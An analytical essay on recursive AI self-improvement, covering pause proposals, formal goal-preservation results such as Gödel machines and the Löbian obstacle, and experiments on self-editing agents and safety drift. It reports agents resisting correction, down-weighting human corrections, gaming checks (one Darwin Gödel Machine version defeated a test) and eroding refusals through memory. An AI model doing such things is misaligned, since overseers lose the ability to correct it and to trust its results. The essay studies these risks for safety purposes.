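Anthropic said in June that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. It expected to slow or pause if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify that they had. One company could stop immediately, it said, but would achieve much less because another would take the lead. A useful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions. They would have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who judges disputes. Checking compliance would be hard, since a company can hide a training run far more easily than a government can hide a missile silo.

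In a joint statement, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated research, but they did not ask for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Fortune (2026) reported that they were concerned about AI systems designing their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control.

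The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, that a slowdown was "literally impossible" because Elon Musk would never agree to one. He also doubted the sincerity of Anthropic, which had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Three months later, leaders at Musk's company xAI endorsed Amodei's plan to slow down. An endorsement is easy to give, but it makes Giansiracusa's claim look premature.

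Supporters of a halt disagree with Anthropic about what to do before an agreement exists. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in one country would not be enough. His plan answers the objection that a halt must let the least careful developer win. But it depends on negotiators recognising failure before the American lead is gone, and on developers restarting slowly after being told they are losing.

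### The cost of waiting

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". He cited the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first and the benefits people would lose. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

These losses would be real, but a small reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh them. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 20 million deaths a year, and a halt delays it by two years. The delay costs 40 million lives. With a world population of eight billion, the halt saves the same number on average if it lowers the chance of extinction by half a percentage point:

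0.005 × 8,000,000,000 = 40,000,000

Someone who puts the danger at 10 per cent therefore only needs to believe that a halt would remove a twentieth of it. But if cautious companies stopped while reckless ones continued, the halt might not reduce the danger at all, or might even increase it.

People could also keep using existing AI during a halt to self-improvement. Anthropic expects major changes even if models never improve again. It points out that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. For both reasons, a two-year halt might delay many cures by less than two years.

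Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are far more informative, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument for slowing down now, and it also supports a temporary halt if researchers are allowed to keep experimenting on existing models.

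### Where to draw the line

Anyone who wants to halt self-improvement must first decide what it includes. AI has helped write the code for its successors for years, and a ban on all such help would forbid much ordinary programming. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei describes a spectrum. At one end, AI makes calculations on chips more efficient or writes code that filters data. At the other, each AI builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to develop AI in this second way.

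FLI's president, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, goes further in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), calling the move towards fully autonomous self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". He and Amodei both oppose full autonomy, so much of their dispute is about how far companies may go towards it.

Requiring a person to approve each step would not be a sufficient safeguard. Conitzer compares the approver to a judge who decides whether to grant bail after a computer has labelled the defendant "high-risk". Even experienced judges tend to defer to such labels, although the setting is familiar and the program is fairly simple. An engineer would find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI that argued that an even more capable one was safe.

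Amodei instead proposes that a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, after developing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future ones. This rule does not require anyone to define self-improvement as a whole, and inspectors could check which model had worked on which project. But a company might avoid the rule by releasing a series of small improvements, none of them "significant" alone, even though ten successive gains of 5 per cent compound to about 63 per cent.

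Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait, even if applied to every small improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver has to stop, and that Anthropic has offered to slow to 85. He makes the optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude remain before AI reaches a critical level, in which case six 14-day waits would add 84 days.

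Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research and development. Inspectors would not need to decide whether a person or an AI had designed an experiment, because experiments by either would count towards the cap. The cap would also restrict safety research unless governments exempted it, in which case officials would have to decide which experiments qualified.

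## Can goals be proved to survive a system's own rewriting?

A halt on self-improvement would be much easier to lift if someone could prove that an AI's goals survive its changes to itself. Researchers have worked on such proofs since at least 2003. They have succeeded for some idealised mathematical models of agents, but not for trained neural networks, and the proofs rest on assumptions that no existing AI meets.

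### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formal system can make statements about itself. One part of the program deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. Another part searches for proofs, starting from axioms (statements it takes as true) that describe the hardware, the environment, the program's initial code and its utility function.

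The machine searches for a rewrite and a proof that running it now has higher expected utility than keeping the present code. Suppose its expected utility over the rest of its life is 500 points if it never changes, and a candidate rewrite would raise this to 510. If another day of searching would produce a rewrite worth 530, keeping the present code is already worth about 530, because that code includes the search. The machine therefore cannot prove that the first candidate is better, and it keeps searching. For this reason Schmidhuber calls every accepted rewrite "globally optimal". Utility covers the machine's whole remaining life, so a proof that one rewrite is good must also account for every later rewrite it leads to.

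The machine can change its utility function only if it can prove that the new function is better according to the old one. This requirement enforces the goal preservation that Omohundro predicted.

The theorem guarantees only that each rewrite is good according to the axioms. If the utility function rewards the wrong thing, the machine will prove that its rewrites achieve more of it. The axioms about the environment can also be false. A delivery robot whose axioms describe every road as dry could prove that it should drive faster. Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning they never lead to a contradiction, but consistent axioms can still have false consequences. For example, if arithmetic is consistent, one can add the false axiom that it is inconsistent without producing a contradiction. The machine therefore needs axioms that are true, at least about its own rewrites.

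The theorem also does not guarantee any improvement, because the machine has to ignore a useful rewrite if it cannot prove that it is useful. Schmidhuber answers that people could not do much in such a case either, but engineers often adopt a change because it worked in a thousand tests. He is more convincing about easy cases. The machine could probably prove that doubling the speed of part of its search is worth the moment it takes to install the change. An agent with an empty fridge at 8 p.m., when the shops close at 8.30, could prove that it should leave now without working out the best route.

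### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a deeper difficulty. They wanted agents that approve successors like themselves, which approve similar successors in turn, the way identical tiles cover a floor.

Suppose an AI runs a city's water supply and opens a valve only if its formal theory, T, proves that the water will stay clean. It wants to build a faster successor that uses the same theory and the same rule. It cannot check the successor's decisions one by one, because it is building the successor to find decisions that it would not find itself. It has to reason in general terms:

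1. The successor will open a valve only if T proves that the water will stay clean.
2. If T proves that the water will stay clean, then the water will stay clean.
3. The water will therefore stay clean whatever the successor does.

The trouble is in the second step. The first AI also reasons in T, so T has to prove, about each statement the successor might rely on, that if T proves the statement then it is true. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove this about a statement only if it can prove the statement itself. In the notation of *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), where Σ is the theory and ⊢ means "proves":

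if Σ ⊢ (Prov(X) → X), then Σ ⊢ X

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains this as a limit on self-trust, in that a proof system can show that its own proof of a statement would be reliable only when it can already prove that statement.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let P be any statement, such as "valve 7 is safe to open", and let L be the sentence "If L is provable, then P is true." Assume that T proves "if P is provable, then P is true". T can then reason as follows:

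1. If L is provable, then "if L is provable, then P is true" is provable, because that is what L states.
2. If L is provable, then it is also provable that L is provable.
3. Putting these together, if L is provable, then P is provable.
4. By the assumption, if P is provable, then P is true. So if L is provable, P is true.
5. That is exactly what L states, so T has now proved L.
6. Since L is provable, step 4 gives P.

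*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists the rules about provability that the argument needs. If a theory T proves a statement, T can also prove that it does. T can prove that anything that follows from provable statements is provable, and that if a statement is provable, then it is provable that it is provable. Ordinary arithmetic satisfies all three rules.

The same argument applies to any statement, not just the one about valve 7. If a theory could prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if the theory proves it, then it would also prove that the sewage valve is safe to open and that 0 = 1, so it would be useless as a guide to action. Schmidhuber's machine has the same problem when a rewrite would make later rewrites depend on proofs that nobody has found yet. His theorem still holds, but the machine may find few such rewrites that it can accept.

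### Descending trust and other ways round

An agent can avoid the obstacle by trusting only successors with weaker theories. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can prove that a successor using T₉₉ is safe, and that successor can approve one that uses T₉₈.

After 100 rewrites the chain reaches T₀, which cannot approve another agent like itself. It gets there in about four days at one rewrite an hour. Starting with a stronger theory only delays that point. Each successor can also prove less than its parent, although self-improvement is meant to make successors more capable.

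According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two ways to avoid this decline. Each produces an endless series of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. In one, each agent checks a different number and trusts its successor if that number does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. If set theory is consistent, every check succeeds, but no agent in the series can prove that all of them will.

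Self-trust can also lead an agent to put off its task forever. Yudkowsky described an agent that has to press a button at some point and can trust its successors completely. It reasons that its successor will either press the button or build an agent that will, so it need not press the button now. Every successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it. An agent that can approve its successors therefore needs a reason to do some of the work itself.

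MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on "Vingean reflection", named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The wiki page *Vingean reflection* defines it as reasoning about a mind, especially one much like one's own, without being able to predict exactly what it will do. In the formal work, an agent may therefore refer to its successor's actions only in general terms, such as "for every action that the successor might take". Fallenstein and Soares thought real AIs were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but they studied proofs because these were the best formal model they had of this kind of abstract reasoning. That seems a fair reason, though it leaves open how much of what they learn from proofs would apply to real AIs.

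Later authors have changed the logic or replaced proof with something weaker. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about itself, and offers two that remain consistent. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers programs that estimate whether a statement is true from arguments that fall short of proof. Löb's theorem does not seem to apply to such programs, so they might be able to trust their own future estimates. But nobody had built one that worked in general when the paper appeared, so this self-trust had not been demonstrated.

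A simpler remedy is to restrict what the agent may rewrite. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting the second agent think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean putting some of its code off limits. The water company could let its AI rewrite the program that searches for proofs but not the program that checks them. Engineers could use T₁ to verify that the checker, which uses T₀, accepts only true statements, so they would not need a proof in T₀ that T₀ itself is sound. The AI could never improve its standard of proof, but it could still become much faster and better at finding proofs.

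### Three agents and an easier goal

Everitt and colleagues asked what an agent would choose if it could calculate the value of every option, and did not address provability. In their example, an AI plays chess through a text interface, and a bug lets it type a command that replaces its goal of winning with one that gives the maximum score whatever happens.

Suppose it wins 60 per cent of its games and each win is worth 1 point. With the easier goal it would get 1 point per game, but would play carelessly and win only 10 per cent. Each future game counts for 0.9 as much as the one before, so a steady income of 1 point per game is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Everitt and colleagues define three agents, which differ in how they calculate the value of the future:

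| Agent | Goal by which it judges the future | How it expects to play later | Value of keeping the goal | Value of swapping | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have at the time | Whatever the new goal favours | 6 | 10 | Swaps |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | As it plays now | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | Its present goal | As it really will after the swap | 6 | 1 | Keeps |

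"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" proves that the pattern is general. The hedonistic agent's optimal choice is always to adopt a goal that scores everything as perfect. It might then care only about surviving to enjoy the score, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent sees no difference between harmful and harmless changes, so it might damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy (a rule for choosing actions) will change only to policies that are also optimal by its original goal, at least in the situations it actually reaches.

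Hibbard had already argued in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that, under some usual assumptions, agents would not choose to change their utility functions. His proof covered agents that modify themselves only when the change is a strict improvement. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) defends this condition on the grounds that nobody would bother to make a change that gained nothing. Everitt and colleagues' theorem is more useful for safety because it holds however the agent breaks ties.

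Their theorem assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will change it, and it covers only changes to the goal itself. The chess AI could leave its goal alone and alter the chess program so that it reports a win after every game.

Designers do not always want a goal to survive. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent would resist correction, and that if its designers meant its goal to change as it learned more about their values, it might turn itself into an agent that no longer learned. It might also stop exploring, because unfamiliar actions usually give worse results at first. The paper's result therefore shows that a goal can survive rewriting if the agent never makes mistakes and its designers made none.

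### How small errors grow

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) drops the assumption that the agent always chooses the best action. The agent starts with a plan whose expected total is at most ε below the best possible. As before, each step counts for γ times as much as the previous one, where γ is less than 1. If each step is worth at most 1 point, the total can be at most 1/(1 − γ).

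A loss of δ at step *t* looks like a loss of only γ^(t−1) × δ from the start. The agent's plan can therefore include any later loss for which γ^(t−1) × δ is no more than ε. Measured when it arrives, the expected loss can be as large as

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

Suppose γ is 0.99, so the most the agent could ever gain is 100, and ε is 0.01, a ten-thousandth of that.

| Step | Largest possible loss of future value, out of 100 |
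|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 101 | 0.03 |
| 501 | 1.5 |
| 701 | 11 |
| 918 | 100 |

The possible loss doubles about every 69 steps. Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to this limit. The agent chooses its next version at each step and behaves perfectly for about 917 steps, then chooses a version that never does anything useful again. From the start, this plan looks almost perfect because the disaster is so far away. An agent that discounts the future more heavily can fail sooner. If γ is 0.9 and the initial error is still a ten-thousandth of the maximum, the agent can lose everything after about 88 steps.

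This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not predict that every such agent will deteriorate this much. They also assume that nobody corrects the agent. If people could check that each new version was still within ε of the best possible, the loss would never exceed ε. The theorem is a strong argument for repeating such checks, but it doesn't provide a way to measure ε in a real system.

Errors of knowledge do not grow in this way. If the agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, it loses at most 2 points out of 100, however often it rewrites itself. But some errors of knowledge cause large losses from the start. In one of Tětek and colleagues' examples, a single bad observation ends all further reward. The agent believes that two actions each carry a 1 per cent risk of this at every step, when one is safe and the other carries a 2 per cent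 risk. Each estimate is wrong by only one percentage point, but if the agent always takes the risky action, it loses about two-thirds of what it could have gained, whether or not it can modify itself.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* offers a more hopeful result for agents that approve copies of themselves. In its model, an error in knowing which future action is best adds to the final error without being amplified. The error disappears only if it shrinks towards zero as the agent learns, for all the observations that different self-modifications might lead to. The model does not show that an agent will learn fast enough for this to happen.

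### When self-improvement destroys learning

An agent could also keep its goal but lose its ability to learn. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) calls the source of this danger the utility–learning tension. A rewrite may raise the agent's score on the evidence it has while making that evidence a worse guide to new cases.

Their simplest example is a program that divides points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1 can change sign once, while one of degree 19 can change sign 19 times, so it can match any labelling of 20 points. Classifying 20 examples correctly is then no evidence that the program will classify a twenty-first correctly. If the program raises the degree whenever this improves its score, each step looks like progress, but the program may end up memorising its examples.

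Statisticians measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree *d* on a line it is *d* + 1. Wang and colleagues consider all the rules that an agent could ever reach by modifying itself, and prove that the agent keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if

VC(all reachable rules) ≤ K, for some finite K

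The guarantee is that, given enough examples from any source, the agent will probably do almost as well as the best rule in the family. The limit on VC dimension has to cover all the rules the agent can reach, taken together. A family with only one rule has a VC dimension of zero, but if an agent can move among infinitely many such families, the VC dimension of their combined rules may be unlimited.

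Wang and colleagues turn this condition into a test with two gates. The agent may accept a change only if the new version stays within a fixed limit on capacity and does better than the old one by a clear margin on data set aside for testing. Suppose each measured error rate could be wrong by 2 percentage points and the designers want a real improvement of at least 1 point. The new version's measured error rate must then be at least 5 points lower (2 + 2 + 1). Each accepted change lowers the true error rate by at least 1 point, so if that rate starts at 20 per cent and the best rule within the limit has a rate of 10 per cent, the agent can accept at most ten changes.

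The theorem is less useful in practice than its "if and only if" suggests. Any program confined to *n* bits of memory has a VC dimension of at most *n*, so every fixed computer satisfies the condition. With a billion bits, however, the guarantee could require billions of examples. The ratio of capacity to data is therefore what matters in practice, and the gates control it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often learn far better than worst-case theory predicts, but argue that a system that can keep enlarging itself cannot count on this to continue. They also assume that all examples come independently from one unchanging source, whereas an AI that acts in the world changes what it will see next.

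Like any rule for accepting changes, the gates work only if the agent cannot rewrite them. Wang and colleagues suggest either protecting the gates from outside the agent or requiring any change to them to preserve the same limit. They acknowledge that they have not solved the problem of how to protect the safeguards themselves.

### Teachability

An AI can learn from data without accepting correction from people. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that a self-modifying AI should remain "teachable", meaning that after any series of changes its controls permit, it can still absorb new information from people, including corrections and changed goals, and use it in later decisions. An AI that keeps running its training program fails this standard if the training no longer changes its behavior.

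The later paper describes the learner at any moment by five parts, written (H, A, M, S, R). The 2025 paper also lists five parts, but it has architecture and computing hardware instead of memory and reward.

| Part | What it controls | How it bears on correction |
|---|---|---|
| H, representation | Which ideas the system can express | It might discard the concept of consent because the concept never raised its score |
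| A, learning rule | How strongly new evidence changes it | It might give human corrections less and less weight |
| M, choice of edits | Which changes to itself it accepts | It might reject any change that would make it easier to correct |
| S, memory and state | Which records and memories persist | Monitoring and sandboxes mostly act here |
| R, reward | What it treats as valuable | Training on human preferences mostly acts here |

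According to Wang and colleagues, today's safety methods concentrate on reward and memory, but a system that controls the other three parts could undermine them. Suppose a hospital's scheduling AI gives its managers' corrections a weight of 1, then edits its learning rule so that the weight halves every month. After ten months the weight is about 0.001. The AI may still schedule operations well and pass every test, but a new instruction about emergency patients will barely affect it, even if the AI has no goal of resisting correction.

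A version of the capacity condition also applies to human corrections. If people can supply only 50 corrections and the system is flexible enough to store each one as an exception, it can satisfy all 50 without changing its general behaviour. Wang and colleagues therefore want the system's complexity to stay small enough, relative to the number of corrections available, for the people correcting it to have real influence.

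A small study on artificial data illustrates the idea. One learner stopped training when its step sizes added up to a fixed budget of 2.40, while another continued to 5.76. Both then received the same limited correction.

| Measure | Stopped at budget | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar data | 0.917 ± 0.004 | 0.915 ± 0.005 |
| Accuracy on shifted data | 0.369 ± 0.058 | 0.370 ± 0.053 |
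| Test loss minus training loss | 0.030 ± 0.034 | 0.058 ± 0.037 |
| Accuracy after correction | 0.6294 ± 0.0436 | 0.6199 ± 0.0408 |
| Gain from correction | 0.0050 ± 0.0039 | 0.0044 ± 0.0033 |
| Gain per unit of change in the model | 0.0796 ± 0.0520 | 0.0610 ± 0.0390 |

The learner that continued kept almost the same accuracy, but the gap between its test and training losses nearly doubled. It gained about 12 per cent less from correction, and about 23 per cent less per unit of change. A third learner, which went only slightly over the budget, fell between the other two on all three measures of correction.

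These differences are weak evidence because, in every row, the averages differ by less than the spread around them. A small drop could still be real if it appeared in nearly every run, but the averages do not show whether it did. The learners also did not modify themselves, since the researchers decided when training stopped. Wang and colleagues call the study a toy and rely mainly on the argument.

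The argument is good enough to justify a test that developers could run now. They could give each new version the same batch of corrections and measure how much its behaviour changes on related cases outside the batch. Wang and colleagues propose rejecting any change that lowers this measure below a set minimum, and reserving part of the model for future corrections so that ordinary training cannot use it up. They accept that this would reduce performance somewhat.

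Teachability also partly fixes the main drawback of Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, which protects its original goal even from its designers. But if anyone can re-teach a system, a thief can too. The definition requires receptiveness to human information but doesn't specify whose, so developers would have to specify whose themselves.

### Does the halting problem rule out a proof?

Some researchers think no proof of safety is possible for a sufficiently capable AI. Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) that no program can always determine whether another program will harm people. They relied on the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable.

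If such a harm-checker existed, it could solve the halting problem. For any program X, we could write a new program that runs X in a harmless simulation and then releases a poison if X ever stops. The new program harms people if and only if X stops, so checking it for harm would determine whether X stops. No program can determine this for every X, so the harm-checker cannot exist.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has argued more broadly that people cannot fully control an AI more intelligent than themselves. In one argument, he imagines giving an obedient AI the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has obeyed. This shows that no machine can follow every order, but refusing a contradictory order and asking what its owner meant would not make an AI dangerous. His point about verification is more serious. A program that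 checks an AI may contain errors, so somebody has to check that program, and then whatever they used to check it.

The halting argument is valid, but it applies to a checker that must give the right answer about every program. Engineers need a proof about only one program, which they can design to make the proof easier. For example, a program that counts to ten and then exits will clearly stop, even though no method can decide whether programs stop in general. A cautious checker could approve a program only when it came with a valid proof of safety, and refuse all others. It would not need to find out whether X stops to refuse the program that releases the poison, and engineers could accept that refusal.

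Schmidhuber gave a similar reply to an objection based on Rice's theorem, a generalisation of the halting result. He argued that the theorem covers infinite classes of functions, whereas his machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin applies the same idea to programs that inspect and modify themselves. She argues that if every modification must carry its own proof, people can prove properties of the whole system even as its code changes.

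A cautious checker also rejects safe programs that lack a proof. It would reject today's language models, because their developers do not design them to be proved safe and nobody has a formal definition of "harm" for a proof to use. The reply to the halting argument is therefore correct but offers little immediate help to a company that wants to know whether its next model is safe. It would help more with the software around a model, such as the program that decides which changes to accept.

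That program would also need protection from the changes it approves. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* that changing the mechanism that governs improvement may invalidate earlier verification. If an AI replaces its checker, engineers must prove the new checker correct before relying on anything it accepts.

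## Does safe behaviour carry over from one version to the next?

Nobody can yet prove that a neural network's goals will survive its own rewriting, so developers have to rely on experiments. A long series of rewrites demands much stronger evidence than a single release. Suppose each rewrite has a 0.999 probability of leaving a system's goals intact. The probability that they survive 1,000 rewrites is

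0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

For a 95 per cent chance of survival, each rewrite would have to leave them intact with a probability of

0.95^(1/1000) ≈ 0.99995

The risk per rewrite has to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 20,000. Engineers would have to observe about 60,000 rewrites without a failure to show this with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that every rewrite carries the same risk, that failures are independent and that nobody repairs them. If some designs are safer than others, the answer changes even when the average risk doesn't. Suppose half of all designs never fail, while the other half have a 0.2 per cent risk at each rewrite. A design picked at random then has a better chance than before:

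0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.57

The risk could also grow as each version becomes less like the ones people tested, in which case 37 per cent is too optimistic.

Correction makes a larger difference. If engineers test each rewrite before installing it and catch 95 per cent of the bad ones, the remaining risk is one in 20,000, and the chance of surviving all 1,000 rises to 95 per cent. They can also repair faults afterwards. Suppose they have a 10 per cent chance, at each later version, of finding and repairing a fault they missed. In the long run, the share of versions with intact goals is

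0.1 / (0.1 + 0.001) ≈ 0.99

This holds for any number of rewrites. A fault appears about once in 1,000 rewrites and lasts for about ten versions. But the result is reassuring only if the faulty versions do no irreversible damage and people can still correct them.

### Good and bad checks

A check can also make matters worse. *RoboVerify* (2026) works out when this happens for a robot that must make a series of reliable moves. In each round, an AI proposes *K* moves, each reliable with probability *p*, and a verifier chooses one. At least one of the moves is reliable with probability *c* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. If the verifier picks a reliable move with probability σ when there is one, the robot gets through *n* rounds with probability (σ*c*)^*n*.

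With *p* = 0.9 and no verifier, the robot completes 20 rounds about 12 per cent of the time. A verifier that chooses among four proposals raises this to 82 per cent if σ is 0.99, but lowers it to 4 per cent if σ is 0.85, because it then picks reliable moves less often than a random choice would. The same arithmetic applies to a series of rewrites that all depend on one check.

Robot experiments suggest that it helps to test each revision before keeping it. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated test in which one AI agent repeatedly revised the software around a second agent, which controlled a robot. Performance declined within a few rounds when the system accepted every revision, but success on unseen trials rose from 51 to 67 per cent when it kept only revisions that beat the current version.

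*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) reports a similar test on three physical tasks. On one task, the system retrained its controller after 30 trials, the new version passed the check, and the success rate rose from 35 to 70 per cent. On another, the new version failed the check and the success rate stayed at 40 per cent. The average success rate over the three tasks rose from 38.3 to 50 per cent, but all of that gain came from the one approved update.

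Strict checks can, however, limit how well a system learns. In a study of artificial data that Luo and colleagues discuss, a very cautious rule rejected every update and a milder one accepted 31.6 per cent. In separate runs, the system learned better when it adopted every update than it did under either rule. A company in a hurry therefore has a reason to loosen its checks. All these checks measured success at a task, so they could have approved a change that made a system more capable but less safe.

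### An agent that edits its own code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs that Schmidhuber's machine requires with tests. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model with fixed weights and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
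2. The parent reads the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes the feature into its own code.
3. The new agent takes a set of programming tests. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50 per cent of problems on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, compared with 20 per cent for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Progress soon slowed when the researchers made the original agent write every change, which indicates that the later agents had become better at improving agents.

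The improvements evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet also carried over to a different model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of problems and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent. This is good evidence that later versions inherit capability, but Zhang and colleagues did not run a comparable test of safety. They isolated the agents from other computers, limited their running time, kept a record of every change and found no sign of harmful behaviour.

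Eighty harmless rewrites would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the risk of a harmful rewrite was below about 3.7 per cent each time. At that rate, almost no system would stay safe through 1,000 rewrites. The experiment also did not cover an AI that changes how it decides which rewrites to accept, because the agents could not edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents. In a separate experiment, one version earned a perfect score by defeating a check instead of fixing the underlying fault.

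A version's score may be a poor predictor of its descendants' quality. Luo and colleagues report that in a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the correlation between an agent's score and the quality of its descendants was only 0.27 to 0.44, where 1 is a perfect correlation. These figures are for programming, and safety might be more stable or less. But a developer who tests only the current version for safety and expects its successors to be safe is making the same kind of inference.

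### Measuring drift

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to measure how far a system moves from its original behaviour as it improves. Their Goal Drift Index, which they published in March 2026, scores four kinds of change in the system's output and weights them as follows:

0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × statistical distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

If the four scores are 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the index is about 0.33. Improvement stops if the index passes 0.44. It also stops if the system breaks all its constraints, seems too likely to undo earlier gains, or is barely improving.

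The researchers tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on three kinds of task, with 63 tasks of each kind and up to 20 cycles of improvement per task.

| Tasks | Quality before | Quality after | Average drift | Broken constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthful answers | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Of the 170 violations, 91 were fabrications and 48 were cases of overconfidence. The system followed rules that a computer can check exactly, such as writing valid code, but often broke rules about honesty. Yet average drift on the truthfulness tasks stayed well below the limit, so a low drift index does not guarantee good behaviour.

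The index measures outputs, but safety depends on what the system will do in untested situations. The index rises when a wrong answer is corrected, because the answer's meaning has changed, but it might not rise when a system's goals change, because the system could keep giving the same answers to familiar questions. The cycles also ran separately on each task, which makes them more like repeated revision of an answer than an AI designing its successor.

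The paper also contains errors. It reports that 173 of the 189 tasks converged, but gives this as 27.5 per cent in one place and 91.5 per cent in another; 173 out of 189 is 91.5 per cent. It also gives the number of tasks used to choose the limits as six in one passage and 18 in another. SAHOO is a useful list of things to monitor, but its results are too uncertain to support a claim that drift is under control.

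### Safety that wears away

Agents can become less safe even when nobody attacks them. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that changed their model, memory, tools or workflow. In one test, an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B did three rounds of ordinary programming work and saved a summary of the strategies it had used. It refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before this work and 54.4 per cent with the summary in its memory. The share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. With the summary, the agent neither refused nor succeeded in the remaining quarter of cases.

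Freezing a model's weights does not guarantee that an agent built on it will keep behaving the same way, because the agent's memory can still change. A safety requirement for self-modifying systems therefore has to cover memory as well. Shao and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that begins to offer refunds nobody has requested because its records show that refunds earn good ratings. They gave leading models 40 invented histories of this kind, in sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60 per cent of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had scored well in ways that harmed the customer or the business. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the results show that the problem can occur but not how often it would in ordinary use.

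They also followed two small models that trained themselves for 200 steps on programming problems they wrote themselves. The share of safe responses, tested every ten steps, trended downward. The training included nothing to preserve safety, so the experiment resembles the opening calculation, in which nobody corrects a fault. Mixing safety examples into the training might give a better result.

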